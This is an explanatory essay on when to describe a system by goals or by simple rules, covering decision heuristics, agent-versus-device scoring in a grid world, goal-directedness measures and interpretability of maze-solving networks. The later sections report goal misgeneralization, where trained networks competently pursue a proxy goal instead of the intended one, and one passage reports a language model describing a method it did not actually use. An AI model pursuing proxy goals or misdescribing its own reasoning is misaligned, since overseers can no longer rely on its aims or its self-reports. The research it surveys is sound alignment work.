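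This advantage is not universal. Gigerenzer and Brighton built an artificial environment with uncorrelated cues whose importance fell steeply, and the greedy version predicted better than take-the-best. Take-the-best predicted better in another environment, where all the cues were closely tied to the answer. Variance explained nearly all of the difference in both cases. Simply counting features also beats take-the-best when there are enough informative cues, because errors from different cues cancel out. Gigerenzer and his collaborators call the match between a heuristic and its environment "ecological rationality". Friedman's requirement that a hypothesis include a statement of where it applies is much the same idea.

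### Whether people follow the rules

None of these contests show that people use take-the-best, though the evidence that they use its recognition step is fairly strong. In experiments that Todd and Gigerenzer describe, over 90 percent of participants chose in line with that step, even after learning facts about the recognized cities that should have changed their minds.

A heuristic for choosing between gambles has done less well. The leading goal-level model of such choices is prospect theory, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. It converts each outcome into a subjective value and each probability into a decision weight, multiplies them, and assumes that people choose the gamble with the highest total. In 2006 Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig proposed a rival called the priority heuristic. For gambles in which people can only gain, it runs as follows:

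1. Compare the smallest gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain on offer, choose the gamble with the better smallest gain.
2. If not, compare the probabilities of the smallest gains. If they differ by at least ten percentage points, choose the gamble where the smallest gain is less likely.
3. If not, choose the gamble with the larger top prize.

In a choice between an 80 percent chance of 4,000 and a certain 3,000, the smallest gains are 0 and 3,000. These differ by far more than 400, so the heuristic picks the certain 3,000. Most of Kahneman and Tversky's participants also chose it, although the gamble is worth 3,200 on average. Prospect theory predicts the same choice because it gives certainty extra weight. Brandstätter and his co-authors reported that, in several older collections of gambles, their heuristic predicted the majority choice more often than prospect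 theory did.

The same rule picks a certain 11 over a 99 percent chance of 100, because the smallest gains differ by more than a tenth of 100. Its proposers therefore restricted it to gambles with fairly similar expected values. Later experiments contradicted it within that range too. Glöckner and Betsch (2008) chose gambles on which the heuristic and prospect theory disagreed, and found that prospect theory predicted people's choices better. Michael Birnbaum found that several small advantages could together change a person's choice, which should be impossible if people decide on a single reason. Johnson, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Willemsen recorded what people looked at. People moved between each outcome and its probability more often than the heuristic predicts, as they would if they were combining the two.

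In *As-If Behavioral Economics* (2010), Berg and Gigerenzer argued that behavioural economists had criticized the model of a rational maximizer as unrealistic, but then kept it and added parameters to the utility function. They saw no evidence that people carry out the multiplications in prospect theory, and thought that its users had fallen back on Friedman's as-if defence. They also complained that researchers often fit these models to known choices instead of predicting new ones.

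They were right about the kind of model it is, but this does not support the priority heuristic, which also made worse predictions. A list of simple steps is no more realistic than a utility function if people don't carry out the steps.

The study of how people catch a ball is a better example of what a process model can add. Richard Dawkins wrote that a player behaves as if he had solved a set of differential equations for the ball's path. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, experiments show that players use several heuristics instead. In the simplest, which works once the ball is high in the air, the player fixes their gaze on the ball, starts running, and adjusts their speed to keep the angle of gaze constant. The player ends up in the same place under both accounts but gets there differently. Someone who had calculated the landing point could run straight to it and wait, while someone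 using the heuristic arrives at the same time as the ball.

### Why a heuristic works

Nick Chater and his colleagues replied in *Fast, Frugal, and Rational* (2003) that showing that a heuristic works does not explain why it works. They argued that explaining this requires a rational analysis, which works out the best behaviour given the goal and the structure of the environment. Such an analysis is a higher-level as-if model, used to explain why people would have a particular rule.

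Chater's team also ran their own test of take-the-best on the German cities, against a neural network, a decision-tree method and two methods that compare new cases with remembered ones. Take-the-best matched or beat them all when training covered up to 40 percent of the cities, but fell behind when it covered more. Henry Brighton later found that the team had scored each method on all the cities, including those it had trained on, which favours methods that memorize. When he scored them on new cities only, take-the-best led at every sample size.

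This correction weakens their numerical results but not their argument. The bias-variance explanation is itself a rational analysis, since it derives the benefit of ignoring information from the goal of predicting well from a small sample. An experiment by Rieskamp and Otto, which Gigerenzer and colleagues report, also fits a rational analysis. Participants played bank consultants who judged which of two companies was more creditworthy. Take-the-best gave the correct answer about 90 percent of the time for one group, and a weighted sum did so for the other. As participants received feedback, choices that agreed with take-the-best became more common in the first group and rarer in the second.

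Unlike the heuristic alone, a goal-level model predicts that change, because people who want to be right should move towards whatever rule the feedback favours. But to predict which company a person will pick on a given trial, we also need to know which rule they have reached. Todd and Gigerenzer add that in many real situations nobody can compute the best strategy, or the best strategy depends on the assumptions made. In those cases, we can predict from the goal only roughly what kind of rule people will use.

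### Networks that learned the same strategies

If rational analysis is right, a neural network trained only to choose accurately should arrive at similar rules without having them built in. Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues tested this in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025). They had Anthropic's language model Claude 2 make up thousands of realistic choice problems, with named features and plausible numbers. They then trained networks to predict which of two options scores higher on some measure, using feedback on earlier pairs in the same problem.

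The networks were trained on three kinds of problems, matching the conditions of an earlier experiment with people. In that experiment, people who knew how the cues ranked in importance, but not each cue's direction (whether it was positively or negatively related to the outcome), relied mostly on one cue. Those who knew the directions but not the ranking weighted the cues equally, and those who knew neither used a weighted combination. The networks showed the same pattern. Jagadish and colleagues measured how unequal each network's cue weights were using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all weights are equal and rises as the weight concentrates on fewer cues. It averaged 0.34 for networks trained on ranked cues, 0.07 for those trained on cues with known directions, and 0.18 for those trained with neither.

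This supports the selection argument about training, since rewarding accuracy was enough to produce behaviour that looks like a heuristic. Networks trained on problems from a hand-written formula showed the same pattern, so the result did not depend on realistic problems. Realism mattered more for predicting people. In two experiments where people knew neither rankings nor directions, the network trained on realistic problems best described the choices of an estimated 73 and 63 percent of participants, ahead of one-cue and equal-weight rules.

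The claim that the networks "use the same heuristics" is still a claim about their policies. Even with only two cues, a network that relied entirely on one would have a Gini coefficient of 0.5, so 0.34 suggests a lean towards one cue rather than exclusive use of it. Unequal weights also do not show that the network stops searching after the first useful cue, and researchers would have to examine the mechanism to establish that.

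### Theories found by an automated scientist

Take-the-best also has new competitors for predicting human choices. In *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) built a system in which language models write psychological theories as short programs and design experiments for which two theories predict different choices. The system runs the experiments on people recruited online and replaces the weaker theory. Participants chose between products using several expert ratings and were told how reliable each expert was. Starting with take-the-best and a weighted sum, the system ran ten studies with 250 people in all.

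The winning theory was a weighted sum in which each cue's weight is its validity raised to a power k, which differs from person to person. At k = 0 all cues count equally, and k = 1 gives the ordinary weighted sum. As k grows, the best cue eventually outweighs all the others combined. For the invented cities, Brunnstadt has the higher sum at k = 1, by 1.49 to 0.87. At k = 5, Aldorf scores 0.50 for football and Brunnstadt scores 0.47 for its railway and university together, so the sum is now higher for Aldorf, the same city that take-the-best chooses.

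The researchers then tested the new theory on an older study by another group. In predicting what share of people would choose each option, its squared error was 0.038, against 0.054 for the ordinary weighted sum and 0.076 for take-the-best. Some people may still use take-the-best, since it is a limiting case of the new theory. But in the system's own ten studies, a rival theory in which each person switches between take-the-best and a weighted sum did clearly worse than the new theory's single formula. Weighing evidence and stopping at the best cue may therefore differ only in degree.

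In another run, the experts gave ratings on a scale instead of a yes or no. The system produced a theory in which an extra point matters more at the low end of the scale than at the high end. Jagadish and colleagues registered their predictions in advance and tested them on new participants. On trials designed so that the new theory and take-the-best predicted different choices, people agreed with the new theory more often, by 27 percentage points. When one option had a one-point advantage low on the scale and the other had an equal advantage high on the scale, people chose the first 58 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from indifference. A third prediction, that moving both options up the scale would weaken people's preference, received only weak support. The effect was about three percentage points, with a 95 percent interval that just included zero.

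### Language models that add with many narrow rules

We can look inside a network for its heuristics, which we can't do with people. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied how several open language models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-J, answer simple arithmetic questions in a single step. They located a small set of units that mattered for the answer, and found that many of them respond to a simple numerical pattern and raise the probability of answers that fit it. For 226 − 68, for example, one unit might favour answers between 150 and 180 and another answers that end in 8. Both units support 158, though no unit performs the subtraction. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics" and found that it accounted for most of the models' correct answers.

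Like take-the-best, each of these rules ignores most of the available information. But the network combines them quite differently, by adding up the effects of many units acting at once. Several weak units can therefore outweigh a strong one, as in a weighted sum.

If we predict the network's behavior by assuming it "wants to give the correct answer", we should expect it to do equally well on any numbers it can read. If the bag of heuristics is the right description, we should expect errors wherever the rules give too little support to the correct answer, even when the problem is no harder for someone doing it on paper. Accuracy should also depend on which combinations of numbers were common in training.

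Later work suggests the rules may be parts of something more orderly. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), studied three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers partly as positions on circles, like the hours on a clock, and add by combining rotations. In the same year, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum, another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

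All of these studies tested models released by 2024 that answered without writing out their steps. A newer model that writes out each step or calls a calculator may get the same sum right by a different mechanism, so researchers have to identify the mechanism again for each way of answering.

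## A triangle in a grid world, scored as an agent and as a device

Researchers can also use a calculation to decide whether to describe a system by a goal or by a simple rule. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, treat the two descriptions as rival hypotheses and compute how probable each makes the system's behaviour. They call the goal-level model an agent and the policy-level description a device.

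They expected the better description to depend on the system. Newton's laws predict a falling stone's path directly, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the shape of that path unexplained. For a thermostat, a rule about when to heat and a goal of staying near the set temperature are about equally simple. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, contains a network that can pick good moves without searching ahead. Describing this network as a device would take a long list of weights, while stating the goal of winning at Go takes a few words.

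### Two models of one path

In the test, a triangle moves up, down, left or right, one cell at a time, through a grid with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). The experimenters set the triangle's moves. It has no network or program of its own, and the calculation uses only its path.

As a device, the triangle reacts to what is in the cell ahead of it (a wall, nothing, or a balloon of one of four colours) and to the direction of its last move. This gives 6 × 4 = 24 contexts. A rule can assign any of four moves to each context, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, deterministic rules. Orseau and colleagues average over all of these and over rules with some randomness, which amounts to learning the rule as the triangle moves. If the triangle has been in a context n times before and made a certain move k of those times, the device model gives that move a probability of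 (k + 1)/(n + 4).

When scored as an agent, the triangle is assumed to be trying to reach one of the four balloons, each with a prior probability of one quarter. It makes a best move towards its balloon with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. Since ε is unknown, the calculation averages over all values from 0 to 1.

Suppose the triangle moves right ten times along a corridor, with an empty cell ahead each time. Moving right is the only best move towards the red balloon and a wrong move for the other three. Under the device model, these ten moves have a probability of

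1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × … × 10/13 = 1/286.

Under the agent model, the probability is about 1/4 × 1/11 = 1/44, where 1/4 is the prior for red and 1/11 is the average of (1 − ε)¹⁰. The other balloons add almost nothing.

Bayes' rule turns the two likelihoods into a verdict. Orseau and colleagues give "agent" and "device" equal priors, so

P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)],

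and the odds for the agent are simply 286/44, or 6.5 to 1.

On the eleventh move, the red balloon is in the cell ahead. The device model has no data for this context, so it gives every move a probability of 1/4. The agent model gives another move to the right a probability of 11/12. If the triangle does move right, the odds rise to about 24 to 1 in favor of the agent model, which gains most in a context where the device model has no data.

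Both models predict each move from the earlier moves alone. This avoids the circularity of Dennett's lectern, as long as the list of goals was written before anyone saw the path.

### Scores for six comparisons

Orseau and colleagues report each result as −ln P(path), the negative log likelihood, so a lower score means a better prediction. If two scores differ by d, the odds are eᵈ to 1 in favor of the lower one. Guessing uniformly among the four moves adds ln 4, or about 1.39, to the score for each move.

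| Path | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 moves | 18.01 | 37.48 | over 250 million to 1 for the device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | about 940 to 1 for the agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 moves, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | nearly 100,000 to 1 for the agent |
| Changing balloons midway, for agents that can switch goals | 64.5 | 30.3 | about 700 trillion to 1 for the agent |
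| The same path, for agents that cannot switch | 64.5 | 92.1 | about a trillion to 1 for the device |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | about 12 to 1 for the device |

For the circling triangle, a uniform guess would score 34.7, which is better than the balloon goals scored. The detour to the blue balloon produced stronger odds for an agent than the direct route to the magenta one, because the agent model allows for mistakes and a long path through a difficult grid supplies more evidence than a short one.

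The random path exposes a weakness in the method. A uniform guess scores 138.6 on this path, better than either model, yet the formula gives a 92 percent probability that the triangle is a device. This happens because the formula divides all the probability between the two hypotheses, even when both predict the path poorly.

### The verdict depends on what is admitted

In the run where it changes balloons, the triangle heads for one, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. If we assume that agents can switch goals, with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t, the path looks overwhelmingly like an agent's. If we assume that every agent keeps one goal throughout, the same path looks overwhelmingly like a device's.

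Letting agents switch goals is reasonable because people often change their minds. If an agent never switches, allowing for the possibility lowers the log-probability of its moves only a little, by at most ln(t + 1) at step t, or about 4.6 after 100 moves. But Orseau and colleagues could have made the devices more flexible too, and they left them as they were. A rule based on the last five moves might have predicted the turn better than one based only on the last move.

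A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was also scored as a device. Orseau and colleagues note that we might be tempted to say it wants to avoid walls, but think we will be less tempted once we see how simple the rule is. They may be right, but their calculation did not test this, because the only goals it included were the four balloons.

An obvious response is to allow every possible device and penalize each one for its complexity. Orseau and colleagues consider giving a device a prior weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length in bits of the program that describes it. However, a program can include a planner, so any agent can be rewritten as a device by adding c bits, the length of the planner. The odds for an agent can therefore never exceed 2ᶜ to 1, however long the path. The prior could also penalize devices for computing time. But agents would not be penalized for planning, so almost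 everything might then look like an agent, and Orseau and colleagues suggest doubling the penalty for the length of a goal to compensate. This may be sensible, but a different adjustment would give different odds.

### Any behaviour maximizes something

The calculation would be useless if it put no penalty on any goal. Grace (2021) gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. If we assign a utility of 1 to whatever it does, every twitch is optimal. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this observation to argue that a system can count as a maximizer of expected utility without being goal-directed in any ordinary sense.

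McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove a version of this objection in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They pair a system with an imagined "teleo-environment" that responds to its actions and sometimes produces a success. The teleo-environment represents both what the system believes and what it wants. The system behaves rationally if no other policy would give it a better chance of succeeding at least once.

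They prove that every deterministic policy is the only optimal policy for some teleo-environment, because one can always build an environment in which success becomes impossible once the system departs from that policy. The theorem therefore covers any network that always takes its top-rated action. A policy that acts at random cannot be uniquely optimal, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies that would do just as well, though this can fail if the system has limited memory.

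McGregor and colleagues call this a "no-go theorem" of sorts for recognizing agents by some special feature of their behaviour. In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they question whether the method Orseau and colleagues propose can, in principle, tell agents from non-agents. The theorem does not make Orseau's scores wrong, because they consider only four balloon goals, far fewer than all possible goals. But it does mean that the scores depend on that restriction.

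The framework also yields a less expected result about beliefs. Suppose a system's first step succeeds 90 percent of the time, leaving it in situation X, and otherwise fails, leaving it in situation Y. The system can't tell which has happened. Action A would bring a second success if the system is in X, and action B would bring a first success if it is in Y. Only one success counts, so the system should choose B, as if it were certain of being in Y. An observer who attributed to it a 90 percent belief that it is in X and the goal of succeeding from now on would wrongly predict A. To keep the attributed beliefs consistent with that goal, the observer has to update them as if the system had not yet succeeded.

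McGregor and colleagues concede that their framework can show which beliefs and goals are consistent with a policy, but not which of these are better or more natural. They suspect that deciding this requires considering the limited resources of real systems.

### Two remedies

One remedy is to penalize complicated utility functions. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2015) combined Bayes' theorem with a prior that makes a utility function less likely the more symbols it takes to write down. Naming one of the four balloons in the triangle's grid takes 2 bits. A utility function that rewards the triangle for following one particular rule has to contain the rule, which takes 48 bits, 2 for each of 24 contexts. If both utility functions fit the triangle's path perfectly, the prior favours the balloon by a factor of 2⁴⁶, or about 70 trillion. If only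 the rule-following one fits, we gain nothing by calling it a goal, because it is no shorter than the rule.

This penalty works less well for systems that make mistakes. A simple goal pursued badly can produce the same actions as a different goal pursued well, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued that Occam's razor is not enough to infer the preferences of irrational agents.

The other remedy is to define utility over states of the world, not actions. Suppose a triangle circles clockwise round a block of four cells in the open. If utility can depend on its moves, we can reward clockwise ones. If utility depends only on position, we can explain why the triangle stays in the block but not why it goes clockwise, because it would visit the same cells going counterclockwise.

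MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) adopt this remedy in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* and point out where it stops working. A language model's actions are the words it writes, and if the utility function can depend on those words, every deterministic model again gets the highest possible score. Someone therefore has to decide which effects of the text, such as a change in the reader's opinions, the model might be pursuing.

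### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It is the amount by which a utility function improves our predictions of a system's actions over a uniform guess. To compute it for a policy π and a utility function U:

1. List every level of expected utility that some policy could reach, from the worst to the best.
2. For each level, take the most random policy that reaches it. This assumes nothing about the system beyond how well it does by U.
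3. Find which of these policies best predicts the actions π takes.
4. Subtract the score of a uniform guess.

For a single decision, the policies in step 2 all have the form

π_β(a) = exp(βU(a)) / Σ_b exp(βU(b)),

where β measures how strongly utility affects the choice. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best action becomes certain. With n actions available, the result is

MEG = max over β of the mean of [ln π_β(a) − ln(1/n)],

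where the mean is over the actions that π takes. For a series of decisions, the terms add up.

Suppose a system has four actions, takes the best one 90 percent of the time and divides the rest equally among the other three. Let the best action be worth 1 and the others 0. The closest prediction comes from e^β = 27, because 27/(27 + 3) = 0.9. The average log probability is

0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln(0.1/3) = −0.095 − 0.340 = −0.435.

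A uniform guess scores ln(1/4) = −1.386, so MEG is about 0.95 nats (units of natural logarithm). A system that always takes the best action has the maximum MEG, 1.39 nats.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that smells cheese on its left or right. If it goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time, MEG is 0.19, and if it always does, MEG is 0.69, the maximum for two actions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets 0.69, because β can be negative and the cheese's position predicts its behaviour just as well. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could put a minus sign on the score in such cases.

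Doubling every utility leaves MEG unchanged, because only the relative sizes of utilities matter. MEG is zero for any outcome the system cannot influence. Without a particular goal in mind, one can search a class of utility functions and take the highest score. For the triangle circling in the open, a search over positions would find the goal of staying in the block. This goal leaves two of the four moves equally likely, so it scores ln 4 − ln 2, or about 0.69 nats per move. The calculation with balloons gave no evidence of a goal in circling, but searching this larger class of goals gives half the maximum score.

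MacDermott and colleagues computed optimal policies in a small grid with a cliff along one edge, first for a single target square and then for larger target areas. The larger the area, the less the true reward helped to predict the policy, because many other policies would also have reached it. The search over utility functions still gave high scores. The optimal policy went to the nearest part of the target, so a utility function that rewarded only that part predicted the policy better than the true reward did. The goal that best predicts a policy can therefore be narrower than the goal it was optimized for.

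It is also hard to separate means from ends with MEG. Suppose a warehouse robot affects the year's profits only through the stock on the shelves. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the robot must then score at least as high for the stock as for the profits. This is useful because observers can find signs of a goal before the end of the year. But they can't tell from the score alone whether the robot would still fill the shelves if the goods stopped selling.

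### A goal compared with a table

The uniform guess is a weak baseline for comparing kinds of description. Suppose that, in the example with four actions, the 10 percent of errors are all the same wrong action. MEG for the same utility function is still 0.95, but a table of the observed frequencies would gain 1.06 nats over a uniform guess. In the situations it covers, a table with the right frequencies can never predict worse on average than a goal. The goal's possible advantages are that it is shorter and may work in situations missing from the table, but MEG measures neither.

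MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a MEG score applies only to the distribution of situations used to compute it. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first action and so spend their time in different parts of a grid. The researchers suggest that interventions might separate true goals, which keep predicting well after conditions change, from spurious ones that happened to fit, but they leave this to future work.

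Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid naming a goal altogether. They generate some policies at random and others by inventing a reward and solving for a nearly optimal policy. The goal-directedness of a new policy is then

G(π) = P(π | generated from a reward) / P(π | generated at random).

They train a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. If it gives a policy a 90 percent probability of having come from a reward, G is 0.9/0.1 = 9. In toy problems with ten states and four actions, the most useful clue was whether the policy ever stayed in the same state. Policies that scored as more goal-directed stayed put less and could reach more states.

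Xu and Rivera also compared versions of the language model LLaMA-2-7B that had received feedback on either one word-piece per answer or all of them. A classifier using the models' internal activations could rank them by how sparse the feedback had been, even on a different set of maths problems. But detecting sparse feedback is not the same as detecting a goal. We also can't predict what a system will do next from a high G in the toy problems, because G doesn't identify the system's goal.

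### Whether goals are in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes how well somebody's formal model fits a system, rather than a property the system has by itself.

In some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, the goal makes no difference to which action is best. A mouse may be looking for cheese in a grid that contains none, or a black hole may replace the cheese and swallow the mouse whichever way it goes. Random wandering then looks the same as perfect pursuit of the goal. A defender of MEG can answer that the mouse's score for that goal is zero, and should be, because a utility that is the same for every action doesn't help predict what the mouse will do. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that, without cheese, zero is also the highest score any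 behaviour can get. They are right, but this is a reason to test the mouse in a grid with cheese.

Their objection about the detail of goals is harder to answer. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger? Would it go for cheese that it could only eat later? We can always add another condition to a goal, and Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to tell which version a system is pursuing. A defender can test many of these possibilities, for example by swapping the cheese for bread or feeding the mouse first. But there will always be further conditions that nobody has tested, so any answer is relative to the goals that were compared.

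They also add a second mouse. If each mouse chooses by predicting the other's choice, the causal model contains a loop, and the available methods for resolving it soon require too much computation. One could instead hold the second mouse's policy fixed and treat it as part of the first mouse's environment. This is often reasonable for networks with frozen weights, but retraining either network would require a new measurement.

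They think looking inside the system doesn't solve the problem. Different mechanisms can pursue the same goal, and a mouse might find cheese by searching for something yellow, with no internal state for cheese. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, but classifiers trained to identify the task from the weights did no better than chance. This is fairly weak evidence against looking inside, because many different sets of weights can perform the same task. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had more success with activations in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They recovered a rough map, including the goal's location, from a language model moving through a grid.

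A defender can accept that the measurements are relative and still think them worthwhile. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that calling something an agent depends on where we draw its boundary, which causes we include, which goals we count as meaningful and which changes in behaviour we count as adaptation. For example, if a network chooses partly at random, we could put the random number generator inside or outside the boundary. They also cite a standard result that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour.

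Abel and colleagues describe these choices as arbitrary but suggest that predictive power might guide them. The speed of a train also depends on a frame of reference, but people who agree on the frame can still measure the speed wrongly. Similarly, once we have fixed the boundary, the candidate goals and the rival rules, we can still be wrong about which goal or rule predicts the next move. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using these measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings.

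Changing the conditions would separate the two models of the triangle more sharply. Suppose the triangle has been going straight towards the magenta balloon, and we move the balloon behind it. The agent model with the magenta goal predicts that the triangle will turn round. The device model's only inputs are the empty cell ahead and the direction of the last move, so it predicts that the triangle will carry on. Orseau and colleagues did not try this, and they would have learned nothing about the triangle from it because they were setting the moves themselves. The test would be informative if a trained network were choosing the moves.

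## A maze-solving network whose training record fits two goals

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) moved the target of a network trained by reinforcement learning, in which the score is a reward for the network's actions. The network chose a mouse's moves through a maze and earned a reward only when the mouse reached a piece of cheese. The walls differed from maze to maze in training, but the cheese was always in the top-right corner.

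"Reach the cheese" and "reach the top-right corner" predict the same moves in all those training mazes, so pursuing either goal would earn the same training score. The predictions differ when the cheese is somewhere else. When Langosco and colleagues put the cheese in random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which a network competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. A mouse that missed the cheese because it got stuck or wandered would show a failure of capability instead. To separate the two formally, Langosco and colleagues borrowed the agent and device scores from the grid world with the triangle. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward but the agent model predicts its path better than the device model does. They tested this on paths they had generated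 themselves. A path to the target's old position scored 14.1 as an agent and 30 as a device, which gives odds of about 8 million to 1 for the agent. A path that got stuck when the starting point moved had a 7 percent probability of being an agent's. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments, so they judged the trained networks by observing their behavior.

A training record can also fit more than two goals. In CoinRun, a platform game, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, next to a wall. The trained network ran past coins placed elsewhere, which fits both "go right" and "go to the wall". Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable, and the network went straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the critic, a component that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall.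 "Go to the wall" therefore described the critic's estimates best, even though "go right" was the better description of the network's moves.

### Predicting the choice at a fork

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks with the cheese placed at random inside a square region in the corner, which ranged from 1 × 1 to 15 × 15 across networks. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied the 3.5-million-weight network trained with a 5 × 5 region. The cheese could be a few squares from the corner during this network's training, so the goal "go to the corner" does not quite fit that training, but "go to the corner and take any cheese nearby" does.

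The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the cheese was outside the training region and the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them, so always predicting "cheese" is right that often. Always predicting "corner" is right at most 28.6 percent of the time, because the mouse sometimes reached neither.

A simple statistical model did better using three distances: the straight line from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and the straight line from the fork to the cheese. The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese as each distance grew. The model correctly predicted 82.4 percent of choices in mazes it had not been fitted to, with a little over a third fewer errors than always guessing cheese.

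This result supports a policy-level description based on a few measurements of the maze. It also counts against describing the network as a pure cheese-seeker, whose behavior should not depend on how far the cheese is from the corner. Leaving out that distance lowered accuracy to 75.9 percent, while leaving out either of the other two measurements lowered it by less than one point.

The distance from the fork to the corner, on its own, predicted the mouse's choices no better than always guessing cheese. That distance should matter too if the mouse has a single goal, in which it values both places and weighs each against the time it takes to get there. It would also be strange for an efficient planner to care about straight-line distance to the cheese, since the mouse can't walk through walls. The evidence that straight-line distance affects the mouse's choices is weaker, though, because in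 networks trained with other regions the estimated effect was sometimes zero and in one case slightly positive.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that works roughly like a coarse map of the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels with high values where the cheese was. To test whether the network used this information, they replaced the values in those channels with values from another maze. In 200 mazes, the swap changed the network's most likely move at the fork 40 percent of the time when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and 11 percent of the time when the cheese was in the same place.

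These results support a mechanistic description in which the channels affect the mouse's moves mainly by carrying the cheese's location. If they carried nothing else, the second figure should have been close to zero. A broader test gave weaker support. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, move probabilities changed by 1.26 percent when the cheese's location was random and by 0.88 percent when it was the same. Mini and colleagues thought this gap was somewhat smaller than it should be if their hypothesis were entirely accurate.

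The researchers could also redirect the mouse by raising just one of the 32,768 numbers at that layer to 5.5. The mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

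Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations, but they could equally encode the network's belief about where the cheese is. In another experiment, they recorded how the cheese's presence changed the values at this layer, then subtracted that change while the mouse was moving. In most of the mazes they show, the mouse behaved as if there were no cheese. Adding the change a second time did not make the mouse pursue the cheese more strongly, although one might expect it to if the values measured how much the mouse wanted cheese. We therefore learn more from the edits about the beliefs in a goal-level model than about the desires.

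Finding such information inside a maze network is not unusual. In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) trained probes on a different maze-solving network. Probes are simple classifiers that read a piece of information off a network's activations, and these could tell with about 99 percent accuracy whether one particular square contained cheese. A probe's accuracy doesn't show that the network uses the information, and the paper's evidence that it does is preliminary.

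The best account of the mouse combines goals with the contexts that activate them. The mouse tends to go for cheese that is nearby and not too far from the top-right corner, and otherwise it heads for that corner. The goals are useful because each one lets us predict many moves in unfamiliar mazes, but we need the policy-level rule to know which goal will apply. Anyone can make a goal fit by adding contexts after seeing the behaviour, as with Dennett's lectern. This rule was also tested on choices in new mazes, and it was still wrong in more than one in six.

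### Opposite desires that produce the same moves

Moving the cheese can separate two goals if we assume that the mouse pursues its goal sensibly. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They describe a system by a reward function R and a planner p, which can be any function that turns a reward function into a policy. Behaviour can show at most that p(R) equals the observed policy π, and many pairs of p and R satisfy that equation.

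Suppose a mouse at a fork can go left to the cheese or right to the corner, and it goes left. At least three pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward for left | Reward for right | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | −1 | Left |
| Takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 1 | Left |
| Goes left whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Left |

The mouse in the second row hates cheese but always chooses the option it values least. Testing it in more mazes won't rule this out, because the option with the lowest value of −R is always the one with the highest value of R. The third planner can also be extended to copy any set of choices. This goes further than the objection that any behaviour maximizes something, because we can't even assume that the mouse is maximizing.

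An obvious response is to prefer the simplest pair. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest computer program that produces x. Running a planner on a reward function gives the policy, so for some small constant c,

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c.

The planner that ignores rewards needs only the policy itself, so

K(ignore rewards and follow π, 0) ≤ K(π) + c.

This empty explanation is therefore at most 2c longer than the best one. Simplicity can't separate a pair from its opposite either, because turning one into the other takes only two minus signs. In the previous section, a preference for short utility functions favoured the balloon over an arbitrary rule only because the planner was fixed as rational.

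Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the pair we would consider reasonable for a human is longer than the empty ones, because it has to specify all of a person's biases. This argument seems less compelling for a mouse in a maze. They also assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which any chosen pair is very short.

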